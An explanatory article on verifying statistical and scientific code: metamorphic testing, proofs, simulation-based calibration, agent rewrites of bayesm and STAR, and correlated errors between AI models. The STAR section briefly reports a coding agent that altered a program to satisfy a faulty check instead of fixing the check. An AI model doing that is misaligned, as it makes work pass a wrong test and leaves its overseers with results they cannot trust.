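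Small details of a relation can determine which faults it reveals. When the tester multiplies the counts by ten, the 99s could become 990 or stay at 99. If they become 990, the script's average rises exactly tenfold and the missing-day fault stays hidden. If they stay at 99, the average rises from 23.95 to 194.95, about eightfold, and the test fails as it should. None of these four relations tests the average that uses future days. Testing that requires a different relation, which states that adding later data must not change an earlier forecast.

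### What relations have found in real models

Pullum and Ozmen applied 11 relations to two epidemic models they had fitted to data from the 1918 influenza outbreak. One model used equations for the whole population, and the other simulated individuals. Kanewala and Chen report that the relations revealed one error, in the part of the individual-based model that produces the output.

*Testing Causality in Scientific Modelling Software* (Clark, Prifling and colleagues, 2022) also reports one bug, in Covasim, an epidemic model that had informed COVID-19 policy in the UK, the US and Australia. Covasim's existing tests ran 88% of its code, but many of them did not check whether the results were right. Two vaccination tests, for instance, drew graphs for someone to check by eye.

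The team simulated 50,000 people for 50 days, with vaccines either available to everyone or reserved first for the elderly. Covasim's results vary randomly between runs, so the team ran each version 30 times for every relation and compared the averages. It expected infections to rise when the elderly went first, because younger people spread the virus more, and they rose by about 2,400. No individual received more than the permitted two doses, also as expected. But the number of people vaccinated rose by 483,506, which is impossible in a population of 50,000.

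The developers confirmed the bug and fixed it. Their notes suggest that the program had been erasing people's vaccination status when it rescaled the population. Clark and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the number vaccinated should have fallen or stayed the same, but no version of the relation would allow it to rise by that much. A one-line check that the number vaccinated never exceeds the population would also have caught the bug, without a second set of runs. The relation for infections was rather weak because it required only that they rise, so a bug that halved the increase would have gone undetected.

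Repeated runs also make the method slow. Testing the effect of a more infectious virus in each of Covasim's 156 locations would take 9,360 runs, or between 156 and 312 hours on an ordinary computer. Clark and colleagues showed that a statistical model could estimate the same effects from about 200 existing runs, with a typical error of around 6%. This makes the test practical for slow models, but too imprecise to detect a bug that changes the effect by 3%.

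*Towards Automated Metamorphic Test Identification for Ocean System Models* (2021) uses known symmetries of the physical system and a machine-learning search to find relations that a correct ocean model should satisfy. For example, in a simplified ocean with identical conditions on both sides, reflecting the starting currents should reflect the results. *Metamorphic Testing of a Deep Learning based Forecaster* (2019) used such relations to find eight previously unknown issues in a forecasting application that was already in use. Four were in the part that calculated correlations, a simple statistical task.

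These counts show that the method finds errors that other testing has missed, but the share it finds is unknown because nobody knows how many errors the programs contained. Planting faults in a program gives a rough estimate of that share. Relations caught 191 of 212 planted faults in the molecule program whose specialists could not recognise faulty output, and 135 of 150 in a simulation of light passing through body tissue. A tool created the 212 faults by making small changes to lines of code. A coding agent that misreads the question makes a different kind of mistake, and I expect relations to catch fewer of those.

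A relation can also be wrong. *Falsification-Based Verification* treats this as the method's long-standing weakness, because testers usually guess relations or infer them from examples.

*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) checks AI-written optimisation models, which search for the best plan within given limits. It replaces the guesses with relations that can be proved mathematically. For example, if a hospital wants the cheapest staff rota that covers every shift, allowing it to hire from a larger pool can't make the cheapest rota more expensive. If the program's result gets more expensive, the program certainly differs from the intended model. The paper also proves that particular kinds of test cannot detect some errors.

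In epidemic and economic models, testers can seldom be certain that an expected relation between inputs and outputs should hold. Prioritising the elderly for vaccination raised infections in Covasim, but it might not have with a vaccine that worked differently. When a relation fails in such a model, the tester has to find out whether the code or the expectation is wrong.

### Proving code correct

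All these tests try particular inputs, whereas a computer-checked proof can cover every input. Someone writes the specification as a mathematical statement, and a person or an AI writes a proof that the code satisfies it. A program called a proof checker then verifies each step of the proof.

A proof about the join in the admissions script might show that the join keeps the total number of cases the same for any two tables in which every region with cases appears exactly once in the second. Tests could not establish this, because there are infinitely many such tables. But the real tables don't meet the condition, because they spell one region differently. The proof would remain valid, but that region would be missing, so the script still needs its check for unmatched regions.

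A proof shows only that the code agrees with the specification. If the specification requires adding up the reported counts but omits that 99 means "missing", a checker will accept a proof that the script computes the total correctly, even though it includes the 99s as real counts. It would also accept a proof that the AI 2027 curve reaches infinity after t₁/(1 − d) months, which is true of the formula but doesn't show whether AI will follow it. When the same coding agent writes both the code and the formal specification, one misunderstanding can affect both. A person who knows the subject needs to read the specification, which is usually shorter than the code.

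Rounding is a more technical gap. Proofs about formulas often use real numbers, which have unlimited precision, while computers normally keep about 16 significant digits. One textbook formula for the variance of n numbers is

(sum of squares − (sum)²/n) / (n − 1).

One formula for the sample variance of n numbers adds up their squares, subtracts the square of their sum divided by n, and divides the result by n − 1. For 4, 7, 13 and 16 it gives 30. Adding a billion to each number doesn't change how spread out they are, so the variance should still be 30, and a proof that assumes exact arithmetic would confirm that the formula gives this answer. In ordinary computer arithmetic, however, it gives −170.67, because the two quantities being subtracted are so large that the rounding error exceeds the difference between them. A negative variance is easy to spot, but with other numbers the same formula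 can return a wrong value that is positive and therefore harder to notice.

A proof can account for rounding by treating each operation's result as the exact result multiplied by (1 + ε), where ε is at most about 10⁻¹⁶ in size, and then working out how large the combined error can become. This takes far more work than a proof with real numbers. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) says that floating-point arithmetic (the rounded arithmetic computers use) and the scale and complexity of its programs have limited its use of formal proof.

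Two projects at the laboratory, which won funding in 2025, are trying to change that. One looks for places in widely used equation-solving software where a calculation could overflow or divide by zero. The other splits the proof into two parts, one showing that the mathematical method still converges and remains stable with limited precision, and the other connecting the method to the actual code. The researchers plan to work on a common form into which compilers translate many programming languages, so they don't have to rewrite each program by hand before proving anything about it.

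## Recovering known answers from simulated data

Testing statistical code on simulated data takes less work than formally proving it correct. For example, a tester who simulates COVID-19 cases chooses the share that end in hospital and can check whether the program recovers it. This check isn't possible with real cases because nobody knows the true share.

### Parameter recovery

A parameter is a number that a model estimates from data. In a parameter recovery test, the tester picks the parameters' true values, simulates data from them and sees whether the program gets them back. For the admissions script, the steps could be:

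1. Choose the true values. Suppose 5% of cases lead to an admission, and weekly admissions scatter around that share with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the logarithmic scale.
2. Invent 50 weeks of case counts.
3. For each week, multiply the cases by 0.05 and by a random factor with the chosen scatter. A week with 8,000 cases then has a median of 400 admissions.
4. Run the script on these data without giving it the true values.
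5. Compare its estimates with 5% and 0.2.
6. Repeat with new random numbers, and then with other true values.

A single run is a weak test because the estimate varies by chance. With 50 weeks of data, the estimated share has a standard error of about 0.2/√50 = 0.028 on the logarithmic scale, so correct code will often return 4.9% or 5.1% rather than 5%. Averaging over 100 simulated datasets cuts the standard error to 0.0028, or about 0.3% of the share, which is small enough to reveal a bug that makes every estimate 1% too high.

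Correct code can still recover a parameter poorly when the data contain little information about it. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a study of how language models make decisions, recovered one parameter well and others only weakly. It used the well-recovered parameter to compare experimental conditions.

### Coverage

The script's variance fault affects only the range, so the tester has to check the range too. Coverage is the share of cases in which an interval contains the true value, so it should be 80% for an 80% interval.

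An 80% range extends 1.28 standard deviations either side of the median. When the median is 400, the correct range is 310 to 517 admissions. The script uses 0.04 instead of 0.2 and gives 380 to 421, which extends only 1.28 × 0.04/0.2 = 0.256 true standard deviations either side. The chance that the real number falls inside is

2Φ(0.256) − 1 = 0.20,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The supposed 80% range therefore contains the truth only 20% of the time. Ten simulated forecasts would probably be enough to notice, since a correct range should contain about eight of the ten results and this one would contain about two.

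The same bug is harder to see at other true values. If the true standard deviation is s, the coverage is 2Φ(1.28s) − 1, which is 75% when s is 0.9, exactly 80% when s is 1, and 99% when s is 2. Cook, Gelman and Rubin (2006), in *Validation of Software for Bayesian Models Using Posterior Quantiles*, warn against testing with such "nice" numbers. Their example is also a program that confuses s with s².

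The number of simulations limits how small an error the test can detect. If the true coverage is p, the share observed in n simulations has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Suppose the tester accepts any result within two standard errors of 80%:

| Simulations | Standard error | Accepted coverage | Chance of accepting code whose true coverage is 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8.0 points | 64–96% | 93% |
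| 100 | 4.0 points | 72–88% | 79% |
| 400 | 2.0 points | 76–84% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 77.5–82.5% | 4% |

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* used 20 simulations for each design, so the estimated coverage of an 80% interval has a standard error of about nine percentage points. Halving that error would take four times as many simulations.

Correct code can also have the wrong coverage, because many standard intervals are approximations that work well only in large samples. Similarly, in *Simulations in Statistical Workflows*, Bürkner, Schmitt and Radev (2025) ran an ordinary, correctly coded t-test on two groups of 40 very skewed observations and got p-values far from the expected distribution. Simulating larger samples helps to distinguish approximation error from a bug. Approximation error usually shrinks as the sample grows, but the script's range would stay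 too narrow however many weeks of data it received.

A forecast can also have good coverage without being useful. A script that ignored current cases and always gave the middle 80% of past admissions would have roughly the right coverage. Bürkner and colleagues therefore recommend also checking sharpness (how narrow the intervals are) and choosing the sharpest method among those with correct coverage.

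### Simulation-based calibration

Bayesian models need a slightly different test. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution for a parameter before anyone has seen the data. It then uses the data to update the prior to a new distribution, the posterior. Most posteriors are too complicated to calculate exactly, so programs called samplers represent them with thousands of random draws. Samplers are hard to write, and a faulty one still returns normal-looking numbers.

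Testing a sampler on one simulated dataset can be misleading. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, describe a parameter whose prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The only observation is the parameter plus noise, also with variance 1. Suppose the true value is 0 and the observation happens to be 2.1. The correct posterior has mean 1.05 and variance 0.5, so its 80% interval runs from 0.14 to 1.96 and misses the truth. A faulty program that sets both variances to 10 gives an interval from −1.8 to 3.9, which contains it. (The paper itself gives the correct posterior's standard deviation as 0.5, which is really the variance. The standard deviation is 0.71.)

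Repeating the test at the same true value doesn't solve the problem. In this example, the correct 80% interval contains the true value 93% of the time when that value is always 0 and 43% of the time when it is always 2, because the prior pulls every estimate towards 0. Coverage is exactly 80% only when averaged over true values drawn from the prior. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) makes the same point about Bayesian inference in general.

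Simulation-based calibration therefore draws a new true value from the prior each time:

1. Draw a true value from the prior.
2. Simulate data from it.
3. Run the sampler on those data and keep, say, 99 posterior draws.
4. Count how many of the draws are below the true value. This number, from 0 to 99, is the true value's rank.
5. Repeat hundreds of times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the code is right, all 100 ranks are equally likely. To see why, write θ for the true value and y for the data. The probability of getting a particular pair is

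p(θ) × p(y | θ) = p(y) × p(θ | y).

The left side describes what the tester did, drawing θ from the prior and then y given θ. The right side describes drawing y first and then θ from the posterior given y. Both procedures produce the same distribution of pairs (θ, y), so for any given y, the true θ is a draw from the posterior. If the sampler is correct, its 99 values come from that posterior too. The true value is then one of 100 draws from the same distribution and is equally likely to land in any position when they are sorted.

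When the histogram is not flat, its shape suggests what is wrong:

| Histogram | Usual meaning |
|---|---|
| U-shape | The sampler's posterior is too narrow, so the true value often falls beyond most of the draws |
| Hump in the middle | The posterior is too wide |
| Too many low ranks | The draws are too high |
| Too many high ranks | The draws are too low |

The tester can rank each simulated outcome among random draws from the admissions script's forecast in the same way, even though the script isn't Bayesian. The ranks would form a steep U, with about 40% of the outcomes in the lowest tenth of the ranks, 40% in the highest tenth, and only 20% in between.

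A U-shape can also appear when the posterior is correct. Many samplers produce each draw by slightly changing the previous one, so neighbouring draws are similar and tend to fall on the same side of the true value. Talts and colleagues therefore keep only some of the draws, such as every tenth, spaced far enough apart to be nearly independent.

Ranks can reveal some errors much sooner than coverage. Suppose a sampler's draws are all a quarter of a standard deviation too high. The coverage of its 80% interval falls only to 78.6%, and it takes about 3,300 simulations for that difference to equal two standard errors. The true value's average rank falls from the 50th percentile to the 43rd, which takes only about 70 simulations to detect by the same standard. Coverage changes less because it records only whether the true value was inside the interval, so fewer misses on one side offset most of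 the extra misses on the other.

### Errors that calibration finds and misses

Cook and colleagues developed the original version of the method and tested it on programs in which they had planted errors. Twenty simulated datasets were enough to expose each error. One program used 5 where the formula needed 5², much like the script's variance fault. In that program, the abnormal results were for the parameter that the faulty line affected and a ratio that included it, so they also showed where to look.

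Their version could raise false alarms because it treated the proportion of draws below the true value as a continuous number, although a finite number of draws allows only certain proportions. Talts and colleagues found that it flagged a correct analysis as faulty, and they replaced the proportions with ranks.

*Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) gives a more realistic example, adapted from a discussion among users of Stan, a popular language for Bayesian models. An exponent was one too small in a formula for handling a set of proportions that must add up to one and be in increasing order. The results were only somewhat biased, and Modrák and colleagues think an informal look would probably have missed the error. The ranks revealed it fairly quickly. The method is best suited to problems like this, where the formula is difficult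 to derive but simulating the data takes only a few simple steps.

The basic method cannot detect a sampler that ignores the data and draws from the prior, because the true value also came from the prior and the ranks are still uniform. Modrák and colleagues propose also ranking the likelihood, which is the probability of the data given a parameter value. With this addition, a sampler that ignored the data failed the check after a handful of simulations. Smaller omissions were harder to detect. When a sampler left out one of 20 observations, the likelihood of the whole dataset showed only a small discrepancy even after 1,000 simulations, though the likelihood of the missing observation revealed the problem relatively quickly.

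The main drawback is computing time. If fitting a model takes one minute, 1,000 fits take nearly 17 hours on one processor, though they can run in parallel. Talts and colleagues suggest about 20 simulations for each bar of the histogram, so 1,000 simulations are enough for 50 bars. Even with correct code, a bar could easily contain from 10 to 32 ranks, so a slight slope would be hard to see.

Two more recent methods build on this one. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior SBC*, test whether a sampler works for the particular data an analyst has observed, rather than for everything the prior allows. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) tries to correct bad intervals as well as detect them. Correcting them makes sense when the cause is a known approximation, but is risky when it is a bug. In the admissions script, recalibration might widen the range to about the right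 size while leaving the wrong number in the code.

### Geweke's test

*Getting it right* (Geweke, 2004) describes an older test that also uses simulated data but generates it in two ways. The first draws parameters from the prior and then simulates data from them. The second alternates between using the sampler to update the parameters given the current data and simulating new data from the updated parameters. If the sampler is correct, both methods produce the same distribution of parameters and data, so averages and other summaries should agree apart from random variation. Geweke used the test to find errors in two published articles.

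Alternating between the simulator and the sampler makes small bugs grow. Grosse (2013), in *Testing MCMC code, part 2*, imagines a sampler that makes the noise variance 1% too large, an error that would be almost impossible to notice on real data. In each round, the simulator uses the current variance to create the next dataset, and the sampler adds another 1%. If nothing counteracted this growth, the variance would double in 70 rounds.

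The test doesn't show where the bug is, so Grosse recommends running it only after tests of the individual parts have passed. The tester also has to add the data-replacing step to the sampler, which some software does not allow. The test needs only one long run, but that run can be slow. In a simple example by Cook and colleagues, it took about four minutes, compared with one minute for their own method.

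### The bayesm rewrite

OpenAI's July 2026 field report on scientific software includes a case in which several of these checks mattered. The R package bayesm, first released in 2005, fits Bayesian models of how people choose between products. Andrew Bai of the University of Chicago and Andrew Ho of OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to rewrite it in Rust, a faster programming language. They gave it little guidance, mostly telling it to continue until it reported that it had finished.

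Bai and Ho could compare each rewritten function with the original. Both versions use random draws, so their results never match exactly. They therefore compared population means, the average of each coefficient across all customers. A rewrite failed if any difference exceeded 0.25 posterior standard deviations. The main test used a survey in which 332 people chose between digital cameras. The largest difference was 0.237 posterior standard deviations, so the rewrite passed. It ran between 2.3 and 9.5 times as fast as the original.

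The agent then added two extensions. One added new samplers based on Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which uses the slope of the posterior to take long steps towards plausible values. The other reproduced a separate package, bayesm.HART, in which customers' preferences depend on their characteristics through decision trees instead of straight lines. Both extensions were wrong, although their results were believable.

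#### The inverted mass matrix

HMC works best when it takes large steps for parameters with a wide posterior and small steps for those with a narrow one. It stores the scaling for these steps in a "mass matrix". One function in the agent's code should have returned roughly the variance of each parameter, but it returned one divided by the variance.

The first tests used a model of customer choices in which all the parameters had similar posterior widths. If every variance is 0.04, for example, the faulty function returns 25 for every parameter. The steps are then all too large by the same factor, and the sampler's tuning of the overall step size shrinks them again. Two versions of the new sampler passed, including the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), which automatically sets how far to travel before each draw. Their population means differed from the reference by at most 0.095 standard deviations,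 and NUTS produced useful draws 37% faster than the old method.

The bug appeared in a model of counts in which one parameter had a posterior about nine times as wide as the others. Its variance was therefore about 81 times theirs, but the function returned a value about 81 times smaller. The sampler barely moved that parameter, but took such large steps with the others that they jumped from one side of the posterior to the other. The jumping even made the effective sample size look excellent. This measure estimates how many independent draws would contain as much information as the sampler's own, and for one version of the sampler it was 3.6 times the number of draws taken.

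Another diagnostic, R̂, compares variation between separate runs with variation within each run. It should be close to 1, and Bai and Ho required it to be below 1.01. In a short run of the count model it was 1.071. When they set the sampler to ignore the learned widths, it could take steps about 30 times larger and came close to passing.

This was the milder kind of defect, because an inverted mass matrix normally slows a sampler, but a long enough run should still reach the right posterior. It went unnoticed for the same reason that a standard deviation of 1 hides the script's variance fault. Cook and colleagues had advised against both convenient numbers and "balanced" test conditions.

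#### The faulty trajectory

The second defect biased a covariance parameter, which describes how customers' preferences vary around the average. NUTS follows a path through the possible parameter values before choosing its next draw, and the agent's code built that path incorrectly. The bias did not appear in the population means, which still agreed with the reference.

Simulation-based calibration did reveal the error, because Bai and Ho ranked that parameter too. The histogram sloped clearly before the correction and was consistent with flat afterwards. The base rewrite's main comparison also used population means, so it would not have caught this kind of error on its own.

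#### A correlation of 0.991

Bai and Ho tested the HART extension on bank data covering 946 customers, with 14 coefficients for each. Its predictions correlated at 0.991 with those of the original package. But for 11 of the 14 coefficients, the average across customers differed from the original by more than 0.25 standard deviations. One average was 1.20 standard deviations too low.

Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, and it ignores any constant difference or factor between them. JPMorgan's faulty formula halved every change in rates, yet its output would have had a perfect correlation of 1 with the correct figures.

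The comparison also pooled 946 × 14 = 13,244 predictions. Some coefficients are much larger than others, and a copy that gets these broad differences right will have a high correlation. Suppose the original predictions have an overall standard deviation S, and the copy adds errors with a standard deviation e that are unrelated to the original values. The correlation is then

1 / √(1 + (e/S)²).

A correlation of 0.991 allows e to be 13.5% of S. The 0.25 tolerance is much stricter because it measures each difference against the uncertainty in one coefficient. For example, suppose S is 2, that uncertainty is 0.2, and all the predictions for a given coefficient are off by the same amount, which varies between coefficients but is typically 0.27. The correlation is still 0.991, but a difference of 0.27 is 1.35 standard deviations, more than five times the tolerance.

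The cause was how the rewrite handled shrinkage, which pulls estimates towards zero so that the model doesn't fit noise. The original package adapts the amount of shrinkage to each coefficient's scale, but the agent had replaced this rule with a single constant. With the constant at its default, the model explained 15.2% of the variation between customers in one coefficient, against 21.4% for the original. A tighter setting gave 6.3%, and a looser one gave 27.2%.

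A setting in between would presumably have matched the original's 21.4%, and an analyst who adjusted the constant until the figures agreed might have thought the problem was solved. But one constant can't suit coefficients with different scales, and none of the settings Bai and Ho tried brought all 14 within tolerance. The number outside tolerance also changed with the random seed, so the count of 11 is partly due to chance.

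#### After the corrections

The HART extension had also been slow, because it rebuilt a large matrix at every step. Bai and Ho report these results before and after the corrections:

| Defect | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted mass matrix | R̂ in the count model | 1.071 | 1.001 |
| Faulty trajectory | Ranks of the covariance parameter | Sloped | Consistent with flat |
| Fixed shrinkage | Range of explained variation as the constant changes | 0.209 | 0.000 |
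| Repeated matrix rebuilding | Speed compared with the original HART | 3.6 times slower | 2.6 times faster |

They then ran simulation-based calibration on the corrected samplers, with 500 to 1,000 simulations per model, and found no remaining deviations. The evidence for the shrinkage correction is weaker than for the other corrections. The 0.000 figure shows that the old constant no longer affects the result, but that would also be true if the new rule were wrong. A new count of coefficients outside tolerance would be more informative, but the case study does not give one.

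Agents can avoid the first two defects by not writing samplers from scratch. In *AI4BayesCode* (Zou, Jiang and Chen, 2026), an agent divides a Bayesian model into parts and assigns each to a ready-made, tested sampler such as NUTS. The agent still writes the formulas that describe the model, so its code could contain an error like the fixed shrinkage constant. The system therefore checks the model's description before generating code and tests the finished sampler.

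### When the simulator is wrong too

All these tests compare a program with a simulator, and none compares either with real data. Suppose a model assumes that weekly admissions follow a Poisson distribution, a standard choice for counts, whose variance equals its mean. If the mean is 400, the standard deviation is 20. If real admissions have a standard deviation of 80, the model's 80% range would contain the true number only about a quarter of the time. But a simulator that makes the same assumption also produces data with a standard deviation of 20, so the program would still pass.

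The tester can catch this by simulating many datasets from the fitted model and checking whether the real data look typical of them. Statisticians call this a posterior predictive check. Real admissions with four times the simulated spread would clearly fail it.

In *Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026), Xu, Zeng and colleagues asked language models to write Bayesian programs from short descriptions. Depending on the language model, 15% to 47% of the programs that ran were statistically unsuitable for the data. Basic tests, which checked little more than whether a program ran and returned finite numbers, caught none of them. In a separate trial with planted faults, a combination of calibration, posterior predictive checks and sampler diagnostics found 62% of the faults without needing a correct program for comparison. Adding a comparison of the programs' predictions with those of several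 standard models raised this to 78%.

The results of such checks can also help an agent repair its code. When GPT-5.1 was told only that the program might be wrong, it fixed 33% of the planted faults that were invisible in the code. When it also received the check results, it fixed 92%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 75% to 100%, but its success rate fell to 25% when it was told that all the basic tests had passed. Each of these figures comes from only about a dozen attempts, though Xu, Zeng and colleagues found a similar pattern when they pooled the results of several models.

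Simulated data are also usually tidier than real data, so they won't expose the 99s or the lost region unless the tester knows about such complications and adds them. Other projects in OpenAI's report also had problems that appeared only with real data.

A mistake made in both programs is the hardest to find. Suppose the same coding agent writes the admissions script and its simulator, both as if the random-number function took a variance, when it actually takes a standard deviation. The agent passes 0.04 in both places, so the simulated admissions have a standard deviation of 0.04 instead of the intended 0.2, and the forecast assumes the same. The 80% range contains 80% of the simulated admissions and the ranks are uniform, but the script's ranges are far too narrow for real admissions.

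Checking the simulator separately would expose this mistake. Cook and colleagues suggest comparing its output with values worked out by hand. In this case, a few thousand simulated admissions would show a standard deviation of 0.04 where the specification calls for 0.2. The check works only if the person doing it has read the specification correctly. If the health service wants a forecast of beds in use and the agent misreads the request as one for new admissions, the simulator, the script and the hand calculation could all give matching results for the wrong quantity.

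## Second implementations and shared mistakes

A second program, written separately from the same specification, may expose a misreading that the first programmer's tests share. Drug companies often use this method, called double programming, to analyse clinical trials. One programmer produces the main results, another writes separate code from the same analysis plan, and they investigate any differences. Engineers have also built such comparisons into running systems. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two examples. Two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart. Railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden, turned red when two programs produced different outputs.

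Sometimes a trusted program for the task already exists. Programmers call it a reference implementation, and they can compare new code with it directly.

### Rewriting STAR

STAR is a widely used program that finds where in a genome each read, a short piece of sequenced RNA, came from. Its developers no longer actively maintain it, so researchers used Claude Code to rewrite its more than 20,000 lines of C and C++ in Rust. The researchers, whose account is included in OpenAI's field report, ran STAR and the new program, rustar-aligner, on 10,000 yeast reads and compared five properties of each result, such as the position in the genome and a score for how certain that position is.

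Agreement between rustar-aligner and STAR stalled at about 90%. Several bugs interacted, so fixing one made other tests fail, and the agent kept undoing its own fixes. The researchers then let the agent add debugging output to STAR as well as to rustar-aligner. They followed single reads through both programs to find the step where the two diverged, and they accepted that agreement might fall temporarily as they fixed the bugs one by one. One recurring mistake was using `>=` where STAR uses `>`, which matters only when the two values are equal.

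When a read fits several positions equally well, STAR chooses one at random. After allowing for such reads, agreement eventually reached 99.815% for single reads and 99.883% for paired ones. But the comparison covered only five properties. When the researchers ran rustar-aligner inside a standard analysis pipeline, they found that it added 33 to the quality scores, which doubled the reported average, and left out information that another program needed to estimate gene activity.

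A sample of 10,000 reads can miss rare bugs too. If a bug affects one read in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains no affected read. Another of OpenAI's case studies involved a dataset of 186 million reads, in which the same bug would affect about 18,600.

Matching STAR doesn't prove that the results are correct, because a perfect copy would include STAR's own mistakes. And when a comparison fails, the new program isn't necessarily at fault. In another project in the report, a faulty check raised a false alarm, and the agent changed the program instead of fixing the check.

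### Setting a tolerance before comparing

Two correct programs can give slightly different answers because computers round numbers, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Programs that use random draws differ by more. Anyone comparing two programs therefore has to decide how large a difference to allow, preferably before seeing the results, because afterwards it is tempting to choose a tolerance that the programs already meet.

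A good tolerance depends on what could cause a harmless difference. In the admissions example, the total number of cases is a count, so two programs should agree on it exactly. Their median forecasts should differ only by rounding, and a tolerance of one part in a million would be generous.

Suppose each program also estimates the chance of running out of beds, which is 13%, by simulating 10,000 outcomes. Each estimate has a standard error of

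√(0.13 × 0.87 / 10,000) = 0.34 percentage points,

and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error √2 times as large, or 0.48 points. A tolerance of three standard errors, about 1.4 points, would almost never reject a correct program. If a difference of one point could change the hospital's decision, that tolerance is too loose. The solution is to run more simulations. With a million outcomes per program, the tolerance shrinks to 0.14 points.

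The tolerance also has to apply to each quantity that matters, because a single overall figure can hide large differences, as the 0.991 correlation did in the bayesm rewrite.

### What agreement establishes

If two programs give the same answer and their mistakes are independent, both are probably right, because two unrelated mistakes would rarely happen together. Mistakes are independent when a mistake in one program doesn't make a mistake in the other more likely. Anyone can check that the answers match, but independence is much harder to establish.

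Suppose each program is wrong 5% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases. If there is instead a 60% chance that the second program shares any mistake in the first, both are wrong in 0.05 × 0.6 = 3% of cases. The last row of this table assumes that two wrong programs always give the same wrong answer:

| | Independent mistakes | 60% chance of sharing |
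|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90.25% | 93% |
| Exactly one wrong | 9.5% | 4% |
| Both wrong | 0.25% | 3% |
| Chance that an agreed answer is wrong | 0.3% | 3.1% |

When two programs agree, the risk of error falls from 5% to 0.3% if their mistakes are independent, but only to 3.1% if they share mistakes. Programs that share mistakes also disagree less often, so they look more reliable than independent ones.

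Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula. If two programs are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the probability that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

When both error rates are 5%, the joint error rate is 0.0025 + 0.0475ρ, and a 60% chance that one program shares the other's mistake corresponds to a correlation of 0.58. Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the joint error rate, from 0.25% to 0.73%. If each program is wrong only 1% of the time, the same correlation makes joint errors about eleven times as common as they would be if the errors were independent. Correlation therefore has the largest relative effect on accurate programs, which people are most inclined to trust.

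### An experiment with 27 programmers

Knight and Leveson tested independence directly. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests before entering the experiment, and then ran on a million more.

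Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, that would have happened on only about 126 tests. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

Several programmers had made the same mistakes. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. One way is to use the angle at one of the points, which is 180 degrees if that point is between the other two and 0 degrees if it is at an end. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Four programmers wrongly compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the experiment used a function that treated nearly equal numbers as equal, so that harmless rounding differences would not count as failures.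 The cosines of 0 and 1 degree differ by only 0.015%, so such a function can treat different angles as the same.

The programmers' shared mistakes more likely came from parts of the problem that are hard for everyone than from the specification. When asked which parts had caused them the most difficulty, the programmers gave very similar answers. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame, since an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities.

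### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with five coding agents, 23 AI models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 initial tests. More than half of these programs never failed in the following million tests, a better record than the students'. But on 429 tests, two or more programs failed together, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

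Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a much smaller circle can sometimes contain them. For example, a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but the circle that passes through them has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake would wrongly report that these points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

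Faulty programs often failed exactly the same tests even when they were written in different languages or by different agents. This happened in 81 of 146 faulty pairs in different languages and 87 of 158 faulty pairs from different agents.

Ron and colleagues also let every group of three programs vote on each answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 per million tests for single programs to 131 for groups of three. More than half of the single-program average came from one program that failed 10,469 tests, and any two better programs could outvote it. The shared mistake was harder to outvote, and the worst groups still failed 419 tests.

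### How often AI models share mistakes

Other studies also find that different AI models make many of the same mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models' forecast errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some correlation is inevitable because an unforeseeable event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, but this affects the human figure too.

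*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models with multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. With few options, models will sometimes pick the same wrong answer by chance. Programs that calculate a number are much less likely to match by chance, so two programs that print the same wrong figure have almost certainly made the same mistake.

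Some apparent shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. In *Taxi* (2026), four AI agents judged whether 2,737 warnings about possible security flaws in software were genuine. All four disagreed with the answer key on 574 of them, compared with about 120 expected if they had erred independently. But about half of these cases came from one software project, where the code the agents called vulnerable did look exploitable. Without that project, all four disagreed with the key on 309 warnings, still nearly five times the number expected for the remaining warnings.

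### What disagreement proves

When two programs disagree and only one answer can be right, at least one of the programs is wrong. That makes it possible to estimate a minimum error rate without knowing any of the right answers. Suppose an AI model writes two programs for the same task, each with probability e of giving a wrong output. The programs can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong, so

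probability of disagreement ≤ e + e = 2e.

The programs' average error rate is therefore at least half the rate at which they disagree. If they disagree on 10% of inputs, their average error rate is at least 5%.

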